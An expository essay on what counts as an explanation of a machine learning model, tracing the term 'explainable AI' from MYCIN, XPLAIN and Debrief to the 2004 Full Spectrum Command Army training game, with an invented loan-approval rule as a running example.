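# What counts as an explanation of a machine learning model, and where the term "explainable AI" came from

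## What it means to explain a machine learning model

An explanation of a machine learning model is anything given to a person to help them understand the model or one of its outputs. It may be a sentence, a picture with some parts highlighted, or the model written out in full. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to systems and methods that produce such explanations. Most of the demand for them comes from settings where a program's output determines a decision about someone, such as a loan, a diagnosis or bail. The people affected by the decision, and those who have to answer for it, often want an explanation as well as the output.

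A model can score well on tests and still need explaining. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct on past records, because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on past records could not have exposed this problem, because the pattern held in those records, so finding it requires someone to examine what the model has learned.

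### Written models and learned models

A model is a function that takes an input and returns a prediction or an action. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) writes it as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. Training, or fitting, sets those numbers from earlier data. By this definition, a neural network with billions of parameters is a model, and so is Newton's law of gravity, whose one parameter is the gravitational constant, which physicists had to measure.

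A small invented example will serve from here to the end. A lender's model looks at three features of each applicant (a feature is one input variable): whether the income is high, whether the payment record is clean, and whether the applicant has held the same job for long. It approves the loan if

*income is high AND (the payment record is clean OR the job is long).*

Three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of applicant, and the model approves three of them. It refuses a loan to an applicant with a high income, a blemished payment record and a short time in their job.

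A credit manager could have written this rule. People wrote predictive models by hand long before machine learning existed. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mentions a 1928 criminological model that predicted parole violations by giving prisoners points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Whoever writes such a rule has a reason for each condition, good or bad, and other people can ask what it was.

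An algorithm could also have found the loan rule in the lender's records of past loans. Rudin describes how one family of such algorithms works. The algorithm searches through a set of logical models, meaning models built from "and", "or" and "if-then", for the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

*(share of past cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of conditions in the model).*

The number λ is the penalty for each condition in the model. If λ is 0.01, adding a condition is worthwhile only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. People choose the features, the set of models to search and the value of λ, but not the conditions, which are included because they reduce the error on past data by enough to offset the penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that people specify how neural networks learn, but not what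 they learn.

A model that an algorithm learned from data can look like a rule of thumb written by a person. Rudin gives the example of a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

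A model isn't hard to read just because it is learned. Gambhir and colleagues go further and take as an axiom that learned models differ from classical scientific ones only in size. That seems right as a point about definitions, but the difference in size matters a great deal. Unlike the conditions in the loan rule, a single number among billions seldom has a name in plain English. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that an automatic algorithm adjusts those billions of numbers in a general-purpose AI model, and that developers have only a minimal ability to explain why the model made one decision rather than another. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what such models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

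### Two kinds of black box

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "black box" for a system that hides its internal logic from the user. According to Rudin, this logic may be inaccessible because the function is too complicated for any human to understand, as with most deep neural networks, or because its owner keeps it secret.

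Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. Experts designed it from surveys, so it is not a machine learning model. It uses more than 130 factors, but judging from its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. A model like this stops being a black box once its owner discloses it. Disclosure does much less for a large neural network, because nobody can understand the model by reading its parameters, even when anyone can download them.

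The lender's rule could be a black box in the second way. It has three conditions, but an applicant who never sees them learns only that the lender rejected the application.

Lipton's strict test for complexity is whether a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan rule passes because a person could do this in seconds. Lipton concludes that no type of model passes automatically. A very long rule list, a deep decision tree (a flow chart of tests on the features) or a linear model with a huge number of inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. What counts as "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, and Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition narrow the disagreement to several orders of magnitude, which is still a wide range.

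FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. In a 2011 report that Lipton cites, the company gave interpretability as a reason for choosing this method.

### The thing explained, the explanation and the person

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) calls the matter that needs explaining the explanandum, whatever supplies information about it the explainer, and whoever receives that information the explainee. In one of its examples, Bob orders a coffee from a smart machine and none comes. Later, an app on his phone tells him that the machine was still cleaning itself. The explanandum concerns the coffee machine, but the explainer is the app, so an explanation of a system does not have to come from the system itself.

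The word "explanation" can mean the process or its product. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explainable AI, reserves it for the process and calls the product the explanans. In that usage, an algorithm such as Grad-CAM is the explanation, and the heatmap it produces to highlight important features is the explanans. In everyday speech the word means the product, and Leue and colleagues also treat an explanation as a piece of information. The everyday sense is more useful for a refused applicant, because the applicant receives a letter rather than an algorithm.

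An explanation can cover a single output or the whole model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls the first kind local, such as the reasons a particular loan application was rejected. It calls the second kind global, which means knowing what patterns are present in general, such as the features that govern how galaxies form. Guidotti and colleagues define "global" more strictly, requiring that a person be able to follow the entire reasoning that leads to every possible outcome. The two standards hardly differ for a short lending rule, but they differ greatly for a large model, because someone may know that the model relies heavily on income and still be unable to trace how it reaches any of its answers.

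An applicant who was refused a loan wants a local explanation, which covers a single decision. A regulator who suspects the lender of discrimination wants a global explanation, which covers the whole model, because a single refusal can look fair even when the policy is discriminatory. Local explanations also tend to be smaller. Lipton notes that a decision tree can be very large even if the path each case takes through it is short.

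Both kinds of explanation concern the model. A true account of why the model refused the loan does not establish whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) stresses that an explanation can be full and valid even when the model is wrong about the world. The asthma model was explainable in this sense, and explaining it would have been useful because it would have revealed a pattern that no hospital should act on.

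An explanation also depends on the person receiving it. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for XAI methods, notes that two people may interpret the same display differently. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes how this causes problems inside organisations. Engineers hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe that they have given a transparent rationale. But managers want to know why one variable outranks another and what would happen if they intervened, which the list does not show. In the loan example, the applicant, the loan officer and the regulator might each need a different explanation of the same three conditions.

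Explanations also differ in when the work of explaining begins. Designers can build a model that people can read directly, which Gambhir and colleagues call the intrinsic approach. Or an analyst can try to make sense of an existing model, which produces a post hoc explanation. In machine learning, "post hoc" usually means after training, though Leue and colleagues use it for any explanation that comes after the event it explains. Rudin writes that the most common form of post hoc explanation is a second model that copies most of the behaviour of the first. In her lending example, a black box predicts that people who are behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan.

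Rudin thinks that explaining a model through a copy of it does harm in high-stakes decisions, because the copy may not work the way the original does. She wants designers to build readable models instead. Lipton is more tolerant, because people's verbal explanations of their own decisions are often useful even though nobody can read the mechanism of a brain. Whether being useful is enough depends on what an explanation has to be, and the literature has two well-known but conflicting phrases for that.

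### The phrases of 2004 and 2017

The term "explainable AI" comes from *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), which describes a US Army training game in which the player could question simulated soldiers about their behaviour. Van Lent and his colleagues wrote that such a system should ideally offer its user "an easily understood chain of reasoning". The chain starts with the order the user gave, runs through what the AI knows and infers, and ends with what the soldiers did.

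The newer phrase comes from a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim, who define the interpretability of machine learning systems as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human".

Both phrases require that a person, called a user in one and a human in the other, can understand the explanation. The 2004 phrase also specifies that the explanation is a chain from a starting point, through the program's own knowledge and inference, to an end point. An account that skipped or invented the middle part would not be the chain that van Lent and colleagues describe. The 2017 phrase mentions terms and a human but no chain, and it does not say that the explanation must be true of the model.

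Under the 2004 wording, the lender must show the refused applicant how the conditions the model applied led from the application to the refusal. Under the letter of the 2017 wording, a clear and courteous sentence with no connection to the model would be enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim are unlikely to have wanted that, because they value interpretability as a way for people to check whether a system's reasoning is sound, and a false explanation would prevent that. Their purpose therefore requires explanations to be true, although their definition does not include this requirement. They also concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive".

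The looser wording does have an advantage, because a chain through a program's knowledge can exist only if the program contains something people would recognise as knowledge. The Army game did, because its developers had written down the soldiers' tasks, but a large neural network may not. A definition that required such a chain would rule out any explanation of many learned models, including partial explanations that help.

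Several later authors have kept the 2017 phrase, or something close to it, and added the requirement that an explanation be accurate. Guidotti and colleagues repeat the phrase almost word for word, then require an explanation to be "an accurate proxy of the decision maker" as well as comprehensible. Paterakis and colleagues keep the phrase as their definition of interpretability and define explainability separately, as something that must also be accurate. Leue and colleagues first defined an explanation as information that contributes to a person's understanding. After considering a case in which the driver of an emergency vehicle asks a traffic system for a safe way across a junction, they changed the definition to require "provably correct" information. That requirement is reasonable for a traffic controller whose engineers have a model of how it works, but it is hard to see how anyone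 would meet it for a large neural network.

The sections below trace this difference between the two phrases, from explanation as a chain that runs through the program to explanation in terms a human can understand. They begin with the expert systems of the 1970s, whose rules people wrote by hand.

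## How expert systems and a simulated pilot explained their reasoning, 1976–1994

Van Lent and colleagues name three earlier systems as the models for their Army game: MYCIN, the Explainable Expert System, and Debrief. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe described in 1976, was a medical expert system, a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying rules that people took from specialists. Debrief answered questions about the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. People had written down the knowledge in all three programs, so each contained something a person could read, but often not what users most wanted to know.

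### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN advised physicians on drugs against infection and stored its knowledge as if-then rules. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, uses rule 543 as a main example. Under this rule, if a patient has meningitis, the only evidence is circumstantial, the infection is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The numbers are certainty factors, which combine judgements of how likely each organism is and how much it matters to consider it when choosing a treatment.

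The program worked backwards from a goal, such as finding the organism behind the meningitis, and looked for rules whose conclusions were relevant to it. Each condition in such a rule became a new goal, which the program pursued by checking further rules or asking the physician a question. A chain of goals and rules therefore connected each question to the diagnosis, and the physician could follow that chain with the explanation commands.

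In a consultation that Clancey reproduces, MYCIN asks whether a patient named J. Smith is a compromised host, meaning someone whose defences against infection are down. The physician types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN prints rule 343, by which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up rule 395, by which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. A third WHY reaches rule 543 and shows that MYCIN has already established its first three conditions. The physician has now climbed this path:

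*compromised host? → immunosuppressed? → receiving corticosteroids? → which organism is causing the meningitis?*

The physician then answers NO. Under rules 343 and 395, this answer also means that Smith is not immunosuppressed and has not received corticosteroids, so rule 543 no longer applies.

HOW works in the other direction, tracing a conclusion back to the rules and answers that produced it. After the consultation, the physician asks how MYCIN concluded that Smith had not received steroids. MYCIN cites rule 395 and reports that the last question before the conclusion was number 23. When the physician asks what question 23 was, MYCIN replies that it was the one about the compromised host, which it needed for rule 343. The physician can also ask about a rule that did not apply. MYCIN reports that rule 543 could have used the fact about steroids, but that its fourth condition was already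 known to be false.

These answers all come from a reasoning trace, a record of the rules, tasks or steps a program went through to reach its output. Traces are hard to get wrong because the program builds the explanation from the same rules it runs on. Suppose the lender in the earlier example put its loan rule into a program like MYCIN. If a loan officer typed WHY when the program asked how long the applicant had been in their job, it would answer that the applicant's income is high and the payment record is blemished, so job length decides the case. It would not explain why the lender cares how long people stay in a job.

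*Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) starts from the claim that both experts and non-expert users are more likely to accept a program's advice if the program can explain it. That may well be true, but accepting advice is different from understanding it. Clancey's attempt to teach medicine with MYCIN's explanations was a harder test of them.

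### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

Clancey built a tutoring program called GUIDON that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had expected to simply apply an existing explanation facility, but after studying the rules closely, he was surprised by how little it could do for a student. He was most troubled by one of the shortest rules, which stops MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight.

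This rule had bothered him for years. In Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalls writing an essay in April 1975, three months after he joined the project, on why the rule was so difficult to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The missing reason runs roughly like this:

*tetracycline in a young child → the drug settles in growing bones → discoloured teeth → an undesirable change to the body → don't give tetracycline*

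MYCIN contains none of the middle steps. They are the same for every child, so the program can go straight from the age to the ban and still reach the right prescription. A physician who typed WHY when MYCIN asked for the child's age could therefore get the rule but not the reason for it. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example. MYCIN's rule for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic, does not mention that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

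Clancey doubts that the experts went through the missing steps and the programmers then dropped them. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. If Clancey is right, even a perfect record of the expert's own thinking would not have explained the tetracycline rule, because a practised expert can take sound steps without going through the reasons they are sound.

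Some of MYCIN's knowledge was also implicit in the order of its rules and their conditions. One rule has the conditions that the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic. The age condition is there only because the rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics, so there is no point in asking about alcoholism if the patient is a child. A trace prints both conditions in the same way, as if age were medical evidence. MYCIN also tried rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when people had entered them. It might therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids only because one rule had a lower number than the other. That explains the program's behaviour accurately but doesn't help a student learn how to diagnose meningitis.

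It is not obvious where to stop adding reasons. Someone could expand the tetracycline rule until it reached the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thinks that people are satisfied much earlier, once the explanation connects with something they already know. Most readers accept that the drug discolours teeth as a reason, without asking why people don't want black teeth. He tried this in a small program that restated the conditions of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a familiar story, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the throat and mouth into the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences.

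Clancey also describes a false explanation that helps students. Teachers had long told medical students to think of bacteria eating glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research had discredited this account, but Clancey still calls it a useful mnemonic. A student who relied on it could infer the correct diagnosis from the test result but would be wrong about why the two go together.

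Clancey's own remedy was a redesigned program, NEOMYCIN. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes how the program represented its diagnostic strategy explicitly and could therefore explain it, whereas MYCIN had left the strategy implicit in the order of its rules and conditions. Clancey had once regarded the reasons behind individual rules as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, but by 1993 he saw them as design rationales, which record what was wrong with an earlier version and why someone changed it. He thought people could produce any number of rationales for or against the same rule. He also wrote that if he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students and challenge them to find clinical cases it could not handle.

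### Keeping the reasons that went into the program

William Swartout found the same gap at MIT in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that advised on the heart drug digitalis. The useful dose is close to the poisonous one, so the program lowered the dose for patients with conditions that make the drug more dangerous. It produced explanations by translating its own code into English. In an example from *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983), a user asked why the program needed the level of calcium in the blood. The program's answer was that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was accurate but did not explain how calcium relates to digitalis.

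The translated code left out things a doctor needed, and it also included bookkeeping steps that the computer needed but that were likely to confuse a doctor. In one explanation, the physician read that the program had added a thyroid disease to its "reasons of reduction" and set a factor to 0.67. Those steps only indirectly showed the important fact that the program was about to lower the dose.

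In the spring of 1979 Swartout ran informal trials to find out what people wanted to ask. Medical students and fellows used the advisor and asked him questions aloud, which he tried to answer while recording on tape. He did not formally analyze the transcripts, but he saw three kinds of question in them. Some asked how the program calculated something, and these were the only ones that a translation of the code could answer. Others asked for a justification, as when one user wanted to know why the program recommended a temporary reduction (the patient had surgery coming up, which can increase sensitivity to the drug). The rest came from users confused by the program's own questions, who asked, for example, what "stable" kidney function meant.

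A programmer could write out the justifications in advance and store them as text. Swartout objects that programmers can then change the code without changing the text, so the stored justifications may no longer match what the program does. A programmer would also have to foresee every question. Swartout compares the typical expert system to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for, though whoever devised the recipe had to know. In an earlier conference paper, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, he says that people need this kind of knowledge to write the program, but the finished code does not contain it.

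His answer was to have a second program write the advisor and keep a record of how it did so. This system, XPLAIN, starts from two stores of knowledge that people supply. The domain model holds facts about causes. For example, too little potassium in the blood makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its normal pacemaker, and so does too much calcium. Digitalis has the same effect, which can lead to a fatal disturbance of the rhythm. The domain principles hold methods, stated in general terms. One of them can be put like this:

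*If a finding causes a danger that more of the drug also causes, check for the finding, and reduce the dose if it is present.*

The principle mentions neither potassium nor digitalis. XPLAIN's automatic programmer, which Swartout calls the Writer, begins with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals, including "anticipate toxicity". To meet that goal it selects the principle above and searches the domain model for findings that fit. In Swartout's simplified example it gets two matches, low potassium and high calcium, and it writes a separate check for each. It then has to decide what the advisor should do if a patient has both. The domain model shows that neither condition causes the other and that their effects add up, so the Writer puts the checks in sequence and lets both reduce the dose. Each reduction is a multiplication:

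*new dose = old dose × reduction constant*

The Writer chose multiplication because repeated subtraction could have produced a negative dose. In one example, the patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the advisor multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. The Writer keeps breaking goals into smaller steps until only built-in operations such as addition remain. This produces a tree with the most general goal at the top and the advisor's operations at the bottom.

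When a physician asks why the advisor needs the potassium level, XPLAIN finds the current step in this tree and looks up the principle and causal facts that put it there. Its answer is that the system is anticipating digitalis toxicity, that low potassium and digitalis both raise the same risk, and that the system will therefore reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the physician asks the same question about calcium soon afterward, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that notes the similarity. XPLAIN uses labels on individual steps to leave bookkeeping out of its explanations to physicians, but a programmer who maintains the advisor can ask to see it.

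Rebuilding the advisor also exposed a medical mistake in the old version, which had treated myxedema, the thyroid disease with the factor of 0.67, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. In XPLAIN, myxedema failed the requirement that its effect add to the others. Swartout and his colleagues went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, so it belonged in a different part of the calculation. The old advisor's trace had shown the faulty step correctly every time. A trace can show that a program followed its instructions, but checking whether those instructions were right requires knowing the reasons for them.

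XPLAIN's justifications go no deeper than causal facts that people typed in. If one of those facts is wrong, the system will derive a faulty program and justify it fluently. XPLAIN also doesn't address the confusion some users had about its questions. Swartout argues that the new explanations are better by comparing them with the old ones, and no chapter of his report tests them on physicians. The comparison is convincing in that the new answers contain the reason the old ones lacked, but it can't show how much a doctor would learn from them.

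The Explainable Expert Systems project took the same approach further, and the word "explainable" appeared in print in its name well before the Army game. Van Lent and colleagues cite an article by Swartout, Cécile Paris and Johanna Moore, "Design for Explainable Expert Systems", and date it to 1994. That date is probably a mistake, because they also place the article in volume 6, number 3 of the magazine *IEEE Expert*, which fits 1991. The phrase was therefore in print by 1991. It may have appeared earlier, since Moore, Swartout and Robert Neches published a journal paper in 1985 on explaining expert systems through records of their development.

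### Debrief and the simulated pilot

Swartout's method requires someone to set out the principles of a field before the program is written. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, thought this impractical for TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot. The pilot had to perceive, plan, guess at other aircraft's plans and react in real time, and how best to represent such knowledge was still a research question. A trace was also unattractive, because more than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run. Johnson's system, Debrief, instead finds the reasons for a decision by experiment.

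In his example, the pilot is patrolling when an unknown aircraft appears on the radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot closes in, destroys it with a missile and resumes the patrol. Afterwards, a user reads a summary of the mission, selects the line "I started using my weapons" and asks Debrief to explain it.

1. It recalls the situation at the moment of the decision. During the flight it has stored the values that changed from one recorded event to the next, and it rebuilds the pilot's state from these.
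2. It disconnects the pilot from the flight simulator and runs the decision again, to check that the pilot still chooses to use weapons.
3. It removes one item from the recalled state and reruns the decision. If the pilot now does something else, that item mattered.
4. It repeats this for the other items, and for the details of any item that mattered.
5. It reports the items that mattered, along with what the pilot might have done instead.

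To explain the weapons decision, Debrief reran it seven times on altered states. Two reruns showed that the other aircraft was relevant, and five showed which facts about it were. The explanation includes, among other things, that the pilot had chosen a path for the interception and that the rules of engagement permitted an attack. It adds that in slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown towards the aircraft to close the distance. The user can then ask why the pilot believed the rules permitted an attack. Debrief's answer is that the aircraft was hostile, that electronic means had identified it and that the surveillance plane had confirmed this. Soar, the underlying problem-solving architecture, stores the result of each rerun as a new rule, so explaining a similar decision later takes fewer reruns.

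Unlike MYCIN's explanations, Debrief's tell the user which facts made a difference but leave out the individual rules that led from the situation to the decision. For an instructor, this is mostly an advantage. The method also depends much less on whether people can read the program's rules, and researchers later applied a similar idea to learned models, calling it counterfactual explanation. However, people still have to list the parts of the pilot's state in advance, and Debrief's explanations are understandable only because those parts have names like "known hostile".

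Removing one item at a time can also miss things. Under the loan rule, an applicant with a high income, a clean payment record and a long time in the job is approved. Removing the high income turns the approval into a refusal. Removing either the clean record or the long time in the job changes nothing, because the other is enough. The test would identify only income as a factor, although the applicant would have been refused if both of the others had been missing. Johnson notes that Debrief may also miss cases where the pilot acted because something was absent, unless the programmers have recorded the absence as an explicit value such as "unknown".

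Johnson reports that fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief in formative evaluations, which are trials meant to guide further development. The pilots found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and for building confidence in it, and didn't much mind the clumsy English. They often wanted to challenge statements in the explanations, which led Johnson to add the questions about beliefs. He gives no figures, and does not say whether pilots who saw the explanations judged the simulated pilot more accurately than pilots who did not. By then the system could explain 66 types of event. The developers of the Army game later borrowed its practice of logging a mission and searching the log for explanations afterwards.

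## Full Spectrum Command and the first use of "explainable AI"

Van Lent and colleagues used the term "Explainable AI" for the question-and-answer feature of Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game. The Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California developed the game with the commercial firm Quicksilver Software to train captains to command a company of light infantry. As in MYCIN and Debrief, people had written the program's knowledge by hand. But while a physician consulting MYCIN wanted to know where its advice came from, the player of Full Spectrum Command had given the orders and wanted to know how the program had acted on them.

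### Orders that seemed to have no effect

The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers, in three to five platoons, against insurgents in a virtual copy of the Army's urban training site at Fort Benning, Georgia. Before the mission, the player assigns each platoon a task for each phase in a table called an execution matrix. During the mission, the player sees the battle only through the eyes of their character, the captain, who may be far from the fighting, and can change the plan by sending new orders. An after-action review follows the mission. This is the Army's usual discussion of what happened in an exercise, why, and how the soldiers could have done better. For the review, the game replays the mission from above, and the player and an instructor can pause or rewind the replay.

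The player gives orders to platoons rather than to individual soldiers, so the program makes many decisions between an order and what a soldier does. Van Lent and colleagues worried that players would feel their orders made no real difference, or would blame the AI for failures their own orders had caused. After a live exercise, a captain can question the soldiers who took part. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, Lane, Core and colleagues describe the research goal as giving players the same opportunity with computer-controlled soldiers.

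### From a platoon's order to a soldier's movements

Two programs control the soldiers. The Control AI handles movement and quick reactions, such as returning fire or finding cover, and must run at least 30 times a second to keep the picture from stuttering. The Command AI runs separately and can take longer. It works with tasks. According to van Lent and colleagues, each task contains conditions for starting it, conditions for success, conditions for abandoning it, the smaller tasks it can lead to, and code that carries it out.

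When the Command AI runs a large task, it divides the task into smaller ones and divides the unit to match. An order to clear a building unfolds like this:

- *clear-building*, for the whole platoon
  - *secure-building-perimeter*, for one squad (about nine soldiers)
  - *assault-building*, for the remaining squads
    - *clear-floor*, for one squad at a time, floor by floor
      - *clear-room*, for a fire team of about four, which ends in movement orders for each soldier

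Once a fire team has cleared a room, the Command AI can give it another room on the same floor. The developers generally followed Army doctrine in deciding how to break up tasks, but departed from it in places because time was short and the Army's experts could not always agree on what the doctrine meant. Watching the soldiers would not reveal these departures.

### The log, the time line and the menu

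The explanation feature depends on a log that the game writes during the mission, using five kinds of record. A weapon-fire record contains the shooter, the target, the range, the chance of a hit and the effect of the shot. A unit-generation record describes a new unit formed by the player or the Command AI, and a unit-update record describes any later change to it. A task-generation record gives a new task, the unit that received it and the larger task it came from, and a task-update record gives the task's new status. A mission lasts between 30 minutes and two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of records.

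The log is too long for a player to read, so the program first picks out nine kinds of key event. Six are deaths and woundings, counted separately for friendly soldiers, enemy soldiers and civilians. The other three are a friendly unit's first contact with the enemy and the start and completion of a platoon's task. Each event appears as a coloured mark on a time line below the replay, and the player can jump from a mark to the time and place of the event. Van Lent and colleagues note that a tight cluster of marks often indicates an important moment.

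During the replay, the player can also click on any friendly soldier and choose from five questions, all about the soldier's platoon rather than the soldier.

| Question about the platoon | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| What is its mission? | Its main task and the smaller tasks one level down |
| What is the status of the mission? | Whether each of those tasks is active, waiting or complete |
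| How is it organised for the task? | The squads in it and the number of soldiers in each |
| How many soldiers are in it? | The total, with the numbers killed and wounded |
| What is its ammunition status? | Green, red (more than 75% used) or black (none left) for each type of weapon |

Each answer has a sentence template, which is English text with gaps for the details. Players can ask only the questions on a fixed menu, all of which the system can answer, but Swartout's trials with the digitalis program had already shown that users ask for reasons as well as facts.

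### One order and its printed answer

Suppose the player assigns *clear-building* to 2nd platoon. When that phase of the mission begins and the starting conditions are met, the Command AI runs the task by ordering 1st squad to secure the perimeter and 2nd squad to assault the building. The log now lists *clear-building* as 2nd platoon's task, and lists the two squads' tasks as coming from *clear-building*. The start of a platoon's task is a key event, so the review will mark it in blue on the time line.

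In the review, the player pauses the replay just after that mark, clicks on a soldier and asks about the platoon's mission. The program has been moving through the log in step with the replay, so it has the state of every task and unit at that moment. It looks up 2nd platoon's task and the smaller tasks under it, then puts their names into a template of roughly this form:

*[platoon]'s mission is [task]. It has [number] steps: [smaller tasks].*

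The printed answer is that 2nd platoon's mission is to clear the building in two steps, securing the perimeter and assaulting the building. If the player then asks about status, the answer is that 1st squad's perimeter task is active and 2nd squad's assault task is waiting.

This answer would help a player who saw 2nd squad standing still and thought the program had ignored the order, because it shows that waiting is part of carrying the order out. The player can probably guess that the squad is waiting for the perimeter, but the answer leaves out this reason, even though the program contains it as a rule about which task comes first.

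### How much of the chain the answers contain

The ideal that van Lent and colleagues had set was "an easily understood chain of reasoning" from order to behaviour. The answers are easy to understand, but they follow the order for only one step. A player who clicks on a soldier crouching behind a wall learns what the platoon is doing, but not why this soldier is crouching. The soldier may be there because of a *clear-room* task several levels down, or because the Control AI reacted to a shot, but the menu has no question about either.

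The program contained some of the reasons that its explanations left out. The Command AI abandons a task when certain conditions hold, for example when a unit has lost too many soldiers to go on fighting. A task-update record contains the new status but not the condition that led to it. The player gets a radio report of heavy casualties during the mission, but none of the five questions in the review is about why a task ended. MYCIN had done better on this point decades earlier, because its HOW command could identify the condition that kept a rule from applying. Van Lent and colleagues also left out Debrief's experiments, so their system could not work out what a platoon would have done in a different situation. Its explanations are closer to a status report than to a chain of reasoning, which they called an ideal and did not claim to have reached.

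Earlier versions of the system also included questions about squads and fire teams, the units below platoons. The developers removed these questions partly to keep the player's attention on the platoons, which are a company commander's direct subordinates. Another reason was that the explanations revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine.

The removed explanations had exposed a fault that no one could have found by watching the soldiers. It is as if the lender in the loan example learned from the printed reasons that its model was using a condition against company policy, and responded by no longer printing reasons. The developers' choice had some merit, since a captain might have learned incorrect tactics from a confident printed answer. But the behaviour stayed in the game, and instructors lost a way of noticing it. Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues report in *Design Recommendations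 to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring* that the game shows the player platoons and squads, while its code uses groups formed around tasks, which typically do not match real Army units. This may explain part of the mismatch.

Two years after the original paper, Core, Lane and colleagues (2006) argued in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* that explanations are useful for finding faults like this. They imagine a simulated rifleman who fails to check the rules of engagement before firing. Without explanations, an observer would have to watch repeated runs until the rifleman fired when the rules forbade it, whereas an observer with explanations could ask about a single shot and see whether the rules affected the decision. By this argument, the squad-level answers were working well when the developers removed them.

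### What the 2003 evaluation measured

The Infantry School at Fort Benning tried test versions of the game in its career course for captains from the summer of 2002 and received the final software in February 2003. American soldiers also took the game to Afghanistan, where they were training captains for the new Afghan National Army. According to van Lent and colleagues, about 20% of the instructors on the Fort Benning course were using it at the time of writing.

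In 2003, the Army Research Institute evaluated the game's value for teaching. Of the soldiers who took part, 88% rated its realism as excellent or adequate, 60% thought the game had high training value, and 18% thought it had little or none. Asked which kinds of realism mattered most, the soldiers ranked the behaviour of their own troops first and the behaviour of the enemy second. Van Lent and colleagues infer that the soldiers were watching the AI closely and that most found it acceptable.

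That inference is reasonable, but it has little bearing on the explanations, which the published results did not cover. People can find simulated troops realistic without knowing why the troops do anything. A high rating for realism is also compatible with the departures from doctrine, because those were not visible on the screen. Evaluating the explanations would have required comparing players who used the menu with players who only watched the replay, to test whether the menu helped them work out what their orders had caused. Van Lent and colleagues planned a separate evaluation of the explanation feature and called it the immediate next step.

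### Why the perimeter comes first

Van Lent and colleagues thought the basic limitation of their system was the depth of its explanations. The program included the rule that a squad must secure the perimeter before the assault begins, but not the reason for it, so it could not have answered a captain who asked, "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" This may be the most important question for a captain in training, because the next building will be different. Clancey found the same gap in the tetracycline rule.

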